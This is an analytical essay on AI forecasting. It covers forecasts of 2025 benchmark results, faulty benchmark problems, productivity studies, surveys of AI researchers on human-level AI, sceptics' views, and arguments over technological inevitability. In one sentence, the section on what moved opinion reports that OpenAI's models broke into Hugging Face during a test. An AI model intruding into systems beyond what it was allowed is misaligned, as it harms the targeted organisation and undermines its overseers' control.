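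By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores survey predictions by 421 people about the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most respondents found the survey through the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

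| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using ordinary computer programs | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
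| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's respondents were almost exactly right about two of the benchmarks and too optimistic about one. The survey may simply have attracted AI enthusiasts in a year that favored optimistic forecasts. But respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so forecasting the next year well did not require extreme views about the long run. Some respondents got Cybench wrong because they assumed companies would not publicize high scores, which might make a model look dangerous.

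The median revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure, partly because the survey gave respondents a starting figure that was too low. That figure, $4.7 billion, used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and by December the true total was around $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

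The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the respondents as frequently cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, policy experts and superforecasters. They were asked to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from results published after the survey closed that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

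Summaries of these surveys should be read with care. The panel's February 2026 survey asked when AI would outperform superforecasters. The forecasting company Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the summary accompanying the survey gave a very different impression from the full report.

Even close observers of AI had trouble keeping up in 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a forecaster reviewed predictions made that January. By early March, the prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too cautious. Another, that AI would not get a paper into a leading mathematics journal, proved ambiguous, though it at first seemed to have failed.

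### Three benchmarks from launch to saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. The MATH benchmark took about three and a half years to saturate. The best score was 6.9 per cent in 2021, and in September 2024 OpenAI reported about 95 per cent for its model o1.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems written by professional mathematicians, was meant to stay difficult for longer than it did. In late 2024 the best models solved about 2 per cent of its problems. In July 2025 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, added a harder level called Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on that level. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the model then solved the only problem that no AI had solved,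 and Epoch declared the level saturated.

The two Tier 4 scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems instead of 50, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections are far too small to explain the rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent, but they make the accurate forecast of 40 per cent for 2025 a little less impressive, because both the forecast and the result referred to a partly faulty test.

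Faulty problems did more damage to SWE-bench Verified. When scores stopped rising near 81 per cent in 2025, Epoch AI doubted that errors were the reason, because earlier checks had found them in only 5 to 10 per cent of the problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score about 84 per cent.

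The forecasters who predicted 88 per cent may therefore have judged the models correctly but misjudged the test. The audit also found that some models had been trained on the problems, which would raise their scores. Because there are errors in both directions, a difference of a few percentage points tells us very little about programming ability.

Replacements for tests like these have become difficult to write. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises Greg Burnham's May 2026 argument that anyone who wants a hard benchmark must now give up at least one convenience: using only text, setting short tasks, easy grading, or choosing things that human experts do better than AI.

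### Why use and output grew more slowly

Benchmark questions usually have clear instructions and answers that can be checked. As Epoch AI points out, even RE-Bench, which imitates AI research, has few tasks running in parallel and gives quick feedback, whereas real projects can involve millions of lines of code. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that although models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict, their usefulness grows at the pace that sceptics predict.

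The revenue figures for 2025 count against this, since AI companies earned much more than even enthusiasts had forecast. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain, and a company may pay for AI for a year or two before it finds out whether the AI saves any money.

Surveys of firms in 2026 suggest that many were at this stage. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), reported that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published the same month, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37 per cent. These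 answers come from managers, who may not know how much of their profit to credit to AI.

Studies of output avoid that problem. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang examined software development, where AI has some of its highest scores. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports their finding that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent.

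A simple calculation shows how both figures can be true. Suppose that writing code takes a fraction $s$ of the work needed for a release, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times faster while leaving the rest unchanged. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/2.8}.$$

This equals 1.3 when $s$ is about 0.36. If writing code is a little over a third of the work, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56 per cent until AI also sped up the other work, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. The real process is messier, and 180 per cent was the largest effect the researchers found, not the average.

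They found no matching rise in downloads. Developers were releasing more software, but people were not downloading correspondingly more of it.

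## Forecasts of human-level AI, 1950–2026

People can check forecasts of benchmark scores within a year or two. But most forecasts of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most or all intellectual work as well as people, give dates that are still in the future. The forecasts whose dates have passed are mostly older ones, and they predicted human-level AI too early.

### Turing and Simon

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about $10^9$ binary digits would play it so well that an average interrogator "will not have more than 70 per cent. chance of making the right identification" after five minutes. He also believed that by the end of the century one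 would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

Turing was right about storage. His $10^9$ binary digits equal 125 megabytes, roughly the memory of a new home computer in 2000. But no program of 2000 could fool interrogators as often as he predicted. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran five-minute games close to the ones he described. When the machine was GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, interrogators identified the human correctly only 27 per cent of the time. His forecast about the game was therefore up to 25 years too early, and people still dispute claims that machines think.

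Turing could put a number on the storage required. He also guessed that sixty programmers might write the program in fifty years, and suggested that teaching a machine as one teaches a child might be quicker. The programs that eventually passed his test did learn, from very large amounts of text. His dates depended heavily on the rules of the test. In a BBC discussion in 1952, the mathematician Max Newman asked him when a machine would stand a chance with no questions barred, and he answered at least a hundred years.

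Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". They were nowhere near this in 1985, and they still cannot do much of the physical work in an ordinary house. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but this took until 1997. Much of the later progress in chess came from faster computers, but in 1965 nobody had a method that would let a machine see, handle objects or use common sense.

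### Ninety-five predictions

Turing and Simon are famous, so their forecasts may not be typical. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a larger sample of 257 statements about AI made between 1950 and 2012. The organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had gathered the statements from books, articles and interviews. Ninety-five of them included a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each forecast to a single year.

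Over a third of the 95 predictions Armstrong and Sotala analyzed put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts and laymen gave similar answers, and recent predictions looked much like the old ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths.

The sample probably underrepresents distant forecasts, because people who expect human-level AI to take three centuries seldom publish a date for it. Laymen's forecasts may also resemble experts' because laymen read the experts. But the predicted dates that Armstrong and Sotala studied stayed about twenty years away for six decades, which is hard to explain if the forecasters knew much about timing. If the true date is fixed and people have a rough idea of it, their estimates should get about a year closer with every year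 that passes.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey avoids part of this problem by asking people who have not volunteered a date. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports that the typical respondent gave even odds that this would happen by around 2040 to 2050. But only 31 per cent of those contacted replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the two men had run.

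AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since run four larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the first survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts instead asked some respondents, chosen at random, when machines could take over every occupation.

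| Survey carried out | Respondents | Where they had published | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML | 2061 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | NeurIPS and ICML | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | Six venues | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | The same six venues | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the last of these, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, more than eighteen months after collecting the answers. It had sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, some of them from people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the survey's main figures but lists the 2022 forecast as 2059 instead of 2060.

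AI Impacts turns each person's answers into a curve of probability over time, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent, so the dates in the table are not those of a typical respondent. A small change in average confidence can move the reported date by several years. In the 2023 survey, the average probability was 10 per cent for 2027 and 50 per cent for 2047, a rise of about two percentage points a year. At that rate, the date would move from 2047 to 2042 if researchers became, on average, about ten percentage points more confident.

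Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Because it fell by more than the eight years that passed, the forecast date moved earlier instead of receding as it had in Armstrong and Sotala's collection. An 18-year wait is still within the range where the predictions in that collection clustered.

### All tasks and all occupations

The two date columns in the table are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks. In every survey it was much later, by 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024.

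Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, suggest that the occupations question "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". This would explain a later date, but it does not match the question. In the 2016 survey, full automation meant that for any occupation "machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply. The researchers did not have to say when employers would buy them. (Sarma and colleagues state that language models did most of the drafting of their report, with people directing, checking and revising it.)

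The order of the questions probably matters more. People asked about occupations began by considering particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then had to name one that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a difficult job will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" (2024) says it is unclear why the gap is so large.

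The way a question asks about time also affects the answer. Some respondents name the year in which the probability reaches 50 per cent, while others give a probability for a fixed number of years ahead. According to Sarma and colleagues, differences in framing can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. This is as large as the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

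Each researcher was randomly assigned one of the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the two groups should have held similar views. If changing the question can move the answer by half a century, researchers probably have no settled date in mind and work one out as they answer. The trend is more informative than any single date, because researchers gave earlier dates in response to both questions in 2023 and 2024.

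Surveys can ask how much work machines could do instead of when human-level AI will arrive. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the median expert thought that machines could already do 21.5 per cent of human tasks, and expected 40 per cent in five years and 60 per cent in ten. These answers are easier to compare over time, but they are hard to check because there is no agreed way of counting tasks.

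### Estimates in 2026

Forecasters in 2026 gave even-odds dates from 2028 to 2050, but they were not all forecasting the same thing.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (April–May 2026) | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (April–May 2026) | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
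| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | One system passes tests of conversation, language, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | One system passes a longer conversation test, exams and programming problems, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project (April 2026) | AI can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff | Mid-2028 |

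The condition on the institute's dates is easy to miss. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey in which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AI of this kind would exist before 2100. If it then has an even chance of arriving by 2050, its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is roughly

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4.$$

The date at which these experts would give even odds without any condition is therefore later than 2050.

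The survey also asked about the panel's own future opinion, so the 80 per cent is the chance that most panel members will agree that such AI exists, which is slightly different from the chance that it will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report after readers pointed out that it had mishandled this distinction in a similar question, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* records. Someone who expects a quarter of the panel to call progress "rapid" may be almost certain that most members will call it something else, so their answer should not be read as a 25 per cent chance of rapid progress.

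Forecasts are easier to compare when they separate when AI will be able to do a kind of work from when it will actually do it. In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25 per cent chance that AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2027, a 50 per cent chance by 2034, and a 75 per cent chance by 2045. He gives even odds that it would then take less than ten more years for AI to actually do half of all knowledge work. Someone who expects capable AI in 2034 and someone who expects AI to transform offices in the 2040s might therefore agree.

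Some forecast dates moved later during 2025 and 2026. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus estimates of the time remaining had fallen from fifty years to five by 2025, which implies a date around 2030, but by July 2026 the forecast for the harder of the two questions was October 2032. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. That December it forecast full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had, mainly because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Then, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his co-authors estimated that the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, was doubling every four to four and a half months. Their dates depend strongly on this trend, so a few new measurements can move them by a year or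 more.

### What moved opinion

After 2022, researchers began to expect human-level AI much sooner. The date forecast in the AI Impacts surveys hardly changed between 2016 and mid-2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Progress in AI is the most obvious explanation, but it doesn't fully explain the timing. GPT-3 and the scaling laws that predicted further progress both appeared in 2020, two years before the 2022 survey, so the date should have moved sooner if it followed the evidence alone. Many of these researchers worked on other parts of AI and may have paid little attention to language models until people around them were using them.

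Answers about particular abilities followed events more closely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares answers from 2016 and 2019. The year by which respondents saw an even chance of AI winning at Atari games moved from 2033 to 2024, and the year for writing simple Python code moved from 2031 to 2028. Respondents were disappointed by progress on other tasks, so they moved human-level translation about a year later and folding laundry about two years later, which general enthusiasm alone would not explain.

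A change in who answers could also move the average. When it announced the results, AI Impacts explained that it had drawn its 2022 sample from two conferences and its 2023 sample from six venues, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. But it used the same six venues again in 2024, and the date still moved five years earlier. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. These researchers tend to expect human-level AI sooner, so under-representing them would have made the date later.

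The questions changed very little. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes almost all of them as identical to those of 2016, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) does the same for the following round. The organisers of the 2019 survey reworded the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so AI Impacts leaves much of that survey's data out of the comparison. New wording cannot explain the trend within AI Impacts' series, but it is a serious problem for anyone who combines different surveys. Müller and Bostrom's respondents in 2012 and 2013 were asked about a much easier target than AI Impacts' respondents in 2024, yet gave nearly the same date.

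The last possibility is that researchers had expected human-level AI all along but now felt able to admit it. Expecting it certainly carried a stigma. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in 2007 that most of his colleagues in universities and industry were deeply sceptical of such optimism, and in 2024 Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI, told Congress that policy discussions often treated human-level AI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy.

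Public discussion opened up in the summer of 2026. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, people who feared a catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until OpenAI revealed in July that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that by early October the non-profit Palisade Research had released interviews about the danger with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

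Social acceptability probably explains much of what people now say in public, but it explains less of the survey results. Researchers answered AI Impacts privately, and those surveyed in 2016 already gave a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence within nine years. Researchers gave the 2024 answers in December of that year, well before the incidents that changed the public mood.

The public still expects less AI progress than experts do. Portfolio reports that this was true for 71 per cent of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions. For example, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10 per cent. Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish expert forecasts from non-expert ones, but the two groups' forecasts now clearly differ. It is unknown whether experts are more accurate about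 human-level AI, but the institute's experts have often underestimated progress on shorter-term questions that have been resolved.

### Fisher and Severini's three questions

People who study the same results still forecast very different dates for human-level AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that this is mainly because the forecasters disagree about history and philosophy, and only secondarily about the technology. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with a looser group of sceptics. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist because he considers the outcome certain, while Bostrom is a weak one because he considers it likely. Weak sceptics make long-range forecasts but expect slower change. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts.

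Fisher and Severini think everyone in this dispute has to answer three questions, at least implicitly, and that none of the answers is open to scientific proof:

- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could people recognise it? The philosopher John Searle argued that a machine which manipulates symbols correctly need not understand anything.
- How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict? The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years, whereas Kurzweil extends his trend from the Big Bang to the 2040s and beyond.
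- Will technological progress accelerate, continue steadily or slow down? This depends on whether innovations appear faster than the bottlenecks that hold them back.

The argument over acceleration is partly about the shape of a curve. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but believes that a new one always takes over, so that progress as a whole remains exponential. Theodore Modis, who supplied much of his data, thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for endless growth. A simple S-curve with a ceiling $K$ is

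$$y = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}},$$

and early on it is almost the same as the exponential $Ke^{r(t-t_0)}$. The S-curve falls below the exponential by a fraction $y/K$, so when a technology has reached 5 per cent of its ceiling the two curves differ by only 5 per cent. Ordinary measurement error can easily hide that. By the time the data can show who is right, much of the growth has already happened.

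Modis's preferred curve has not made his forecasts reliable either. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has reached about 92 per cent. In 1909, by contrast, the historian Henry Adams argued from the growth of coal production that progress would become practically vertical by 2025 at the latest.

Fisher and Severini are right that no benchmark score can settle these questions, but they understate how much the evidence matters. The definition used by AI Impacts concerns what machines can do and at what cost, so a machine could satisfy it even if Searle were right that it understood nothing. Whether progress is accelerating is also partly an empirical matter. Fisher and Severini themselves cite economists who measured research productivity and found that it halves about every 13 years. Deciding how long to trust such a trend does require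 judgement, and they have a good case for consulting historians as well as computer scientists about that.

They also point out that surveys can hide assumptions. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's cosmic arguments and relied on expert surveys instead. But people who already take human-level AI seriously are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, and some of them may have taken their dates from Kurzweil.

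### The sceptics

Few prominent sceptics in 2026 claimed that human-level AI is impossible. Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, expects it but thinks most companies are building the wrong thing. In September 2026 the French magazine *Alliancy* reported that he considered large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves, and he left Meta to start a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in a scene. If he is right, forecasts based on language models rely on progress in a method that will not reach human-level AI.

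Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hinted that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, might mark the start of the era of human-level AI. By 7 September, Gary Marcus was disputing this. Marcus has long argued that neural networks fail on cases that differ from their training data. In 2020 he published a list of GPT-3's mistakes, many of which later models no longer make. His general argument still stands, because high exam scores do not guarantee reliable work in unfamiliar situations.

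The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), comparing AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing new methods, turning them into useful products and getting organisations to adopt those products, and each stage has its own delays. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to rearrange their buildings and work to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly, and think people can keep control of it during that time.

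Their view fits the gap between rapidly rising benchmark scores and slower gains in output. It is mainly a forecast of what happens after AI can do people's jobs, so it is compatible with some early dates for that ability. Alexander accepts that adoption is difficult but questions how long it must take. Personal computers took about twenty years to go from being useful in most jobs to being used in them, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' revenue did at the same stage. Unlike electric motors, a sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own adoption.

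LeCun's claim that something important is missing has a good deal of support. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4 per cent thought artificial general intelligence required a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough. The poll defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not originally trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6 per cent thought a breakthrough was needed for superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond the best human experts.

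Yet 22.3 per cent of the same people said that artificial general intelligence already existed, and another 43.7 per cent expected it within five years. These groups total 66 per cent, so at least 18 per cent of respondents must have given one of these answers and also said that it required a breakthrough. Some may have meant that the breakthrough had already happened. The others were predicting the date of a missing discovery, which no trend can justify. The sample is small, but it suggests that people who believe a discovery is missing do not always expect a long wait.

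### A possible intelligence explosion

Other researchers think AI might make the missing discoveries itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) describes AI systems as on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. This could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI makes years of progress in months or less. The paper treats the evidence as preliminary and acknowledges "much uncertainty". It calls for governments to learn more about what is happening inside AI companies, because the consequences could be extreme.

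AI already writes most of the code at these companies, but research also needs computers on which to run experiments. Suppose that the speed of progress depends on research labour $L$ and computing power $C$ as

$$R = L^{a}\,C^{1-a}.$$

If AI supplies a thousand times as much labour and computing power stays the same, progress becomes about 32 times faster when $a$ is 0.5, but only twice as fast when $a$ is 0.1. Nobody knows the right value, or whether a formula of this kind still applies when labour is so much more plentiful than computing power. Alexander calls this one of the largest gaps in his forecast, and thinks the process could either stall for lack of computing power or become extremely fast.

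AI companies can best measure how much AI speeds up their work, but they may not want to publish the results. Sarma and colleagues recommend common standards for tracking this speedup. They suggest that people who expect human-level AI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, or can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own.

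## Were these technologies inevitable once the conditions were in place?

Forecasts of human-level AI usually ask when it will arrive, and many take for granted that it will. People who call a technology inevitable may be making any of four claims:

- Someone will make the discovery, provided that research continues.
- The discovery will come at about a particular time, soon after its enabling conditions are in place.
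- People will adopt the technology.
- Its effects on society are fixed.

The discovery of nuclear fission seems to have been closer to inevitable than the adoption of nuclear power. Several laboratories were bombarding uranium in 1938, so someone would almost certainly have recognised fission within a few years. But countries with the same knowledge used it very differently. By 2000, France got most of its electricity from reactors, while Denmark had no nuclear power stations.

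### Multiple discovery

The main evidence for the claim about discovery is multiple discovery, which Heilbroner also used in his case for a fixed order. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as the calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They reasoned that the supply of talented people changes little between generations, so when several of them reach the same result at once, the likely cause is the knowledge and tools they share. By this reasoning, somebody will build a steamboat once a society has boats and steam engines.

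The sociologist Robert K. Merton developed the argument in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, and he concluded that these were "in principle the dominant pattern" in science. He argued that many discoveries are credited to one person only because other researchers gave up when they saw the result in print. He also pointed out that scientists hurry to publish, which makes sense only if they expect someone else to get there soon. His explanation for single discoveries is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because even a discovery by one person can be counted as support for it.

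In *What Technology Wants* (2010), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that general kinds of invention are inevitable but their details are not. For example, more than twenty people made incandescent bulbs before Edison, but their filaments and shapes varied. Kelly's view allows for the variety of designs that Pinch and Bijker found in bicycles.

Chance would also produce multiple discoveries if enough people were trying. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this in 1963 with a thousand ripe apples and a thousand blindfolded people, who each reach for one. The expected number of apples that exactly $k$ people reach for is

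$$1000 \times \frac{e^{-1}}{k!}.$$

| People reaching for the same apple | Expected number of apples | Merton's count of discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |

The match is less impressive than it looks, because Price could choose the number of apples to suit the data. But if the model is roughly right, more than a third of the ripe apples stay on the tree. So even if many discoveries were made more than once, many others may not have been made when they first became possible.

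If an average of $\mu$ people attempt each discovery, the share that nobody makes is $e^{-\mu}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $\mu$ is 3 and below 1 per cent when it is 5. This supports Dafoe's view that a discovery becomes hard to miss as more people become able to attempt it. The model overstates the chance of discovery, however, because people don't always notice what they have found. Several laboratories split uranium or thorium in the 1930s without realising it.

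Multiple discoveries are weaker evidence about timing, because a gap that is short in the history of technology can still be a large error in a forecast. By Merton's count, about a fifth of multiple discoveries occurred within a single year, but in about a third of cases the discoverers were ten or more years apart.

Critics also object that the people on these lists often discovered different things, but two inventors of aluminium smelting found the same process. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each dissolved aluminium oxide in the molten mineral cryolite and separated out the metal with an electric current. Neither knew of the other's work, and smelters still use the method. The date also makes sense, because chemists had made aluminium with current from batteries in the 1850s, but it was far too expensive until dynamos made large currents cheap.

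The conservation of energy is a much weaker case, although textbooks often credit several people with discovering it in the 1840s. The historian Thomas Kuhn examined twelve supposed discoverers in a 1959 essay and found that no two of them had said the same thing. Some had measured how much heat a given amount of work produces, while others had argued that all the forces of nature are really one. They look like co-discoverers mainly because later physicists knew how their ideas were connected.

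Lists of multiple discoveries also leave out inventions that came long after they were feasible, such as the flying shuttle, which John Kay patented in 1733. Until then, weavers passed the shuttle through the threads by hand, and a wide cloth needed two people. Kay put the shuttle on a track so that one weaver could jerk it across with a cord. The economic historian Anton Howes points out that this took only wood and string, and that people had been weaving for thousands of years and demand for cloth was enormous. He suggests that people had lacked the habit of looking for improvements. He may be right, but nobody could have used that condition to predict when the invention would come.

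### The Mechanize essay

In October 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, applied the argument from multiple discovery to AI. *The future of AI is already written* claims that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, and says that any barriers people put in the stream's way only delay it.

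Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It builds simulated work tasks for training AI agents, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Engineers who believe automation will come whatever they do have less reason to refuse to work on it.

Barnett and colleagues support the claim about discovery with aluminium, the jet engine and the telephone. They also compare Spain with the Aztec empire. The two societies had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, currency, monumental buildings and a standing army. The telephone is a weaker example than they suggest, because Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray may not have designed it independently. Their lawyers filed papers for similar designs on the same day, but a patent examiner later swore that he had shown Gray's papers to Bell, contradicting his own earlier statement.

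One estimate, based on the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, is that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. This is only one example, and the delay can be much longer. The flying shuttle, for instance, seems to have been feasible long before it was invented.

Their argument depends most on adoption. They admit that governments have held back nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, gas and hydroelectric power could replace it. They expect control to fail when a technology has no substitute and offers a large, quick advantage. Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad in the early nineteenth century, and the United States failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. They think AI that replaces workers will be at least as hard to stop, because AI that only assists workers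 still needs a person for every job. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms.

Nuclear weapons, determinists' main example of a technology that nobody could stop, have spread less than people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although many others could have built them.

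### Replies to Mechanize

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies to the essay point by point. He also has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that represents individual people. He answers the Aztec comparison with the example of the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not build carts, even though the Maya built long paved roads. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull a cart, but Drago says they could have pushed handcarts. His example counts against the claim about adoption but not the claim about discovery, because Mesoamericans had discovered the wheel.

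Several of Drago's other examples concern timing. The ancient Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens, and nothing as complex appeared again until at least the fourteenth century. Governments subsidised renewable energy while it was still too expensive to compete, which gave manufacturers the practice they needed to make it cheap. (Drago says renewables now supply close to half of all electricity, but the world figure for 2024 was about a third.) The American government also paid to reach the Moon long before there was any commercial reason to go.

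Drago argues that people's choices also made AI arrive sooner. Google published the transformer when it could have kept it secret, donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. He thinks decisions like these have brought general AI decades closer. That is probably too strong, since cheap computing would have led somebody else to train large language models before long. But even a few years would matter a great deal to anyone trying to prepare for the technology.

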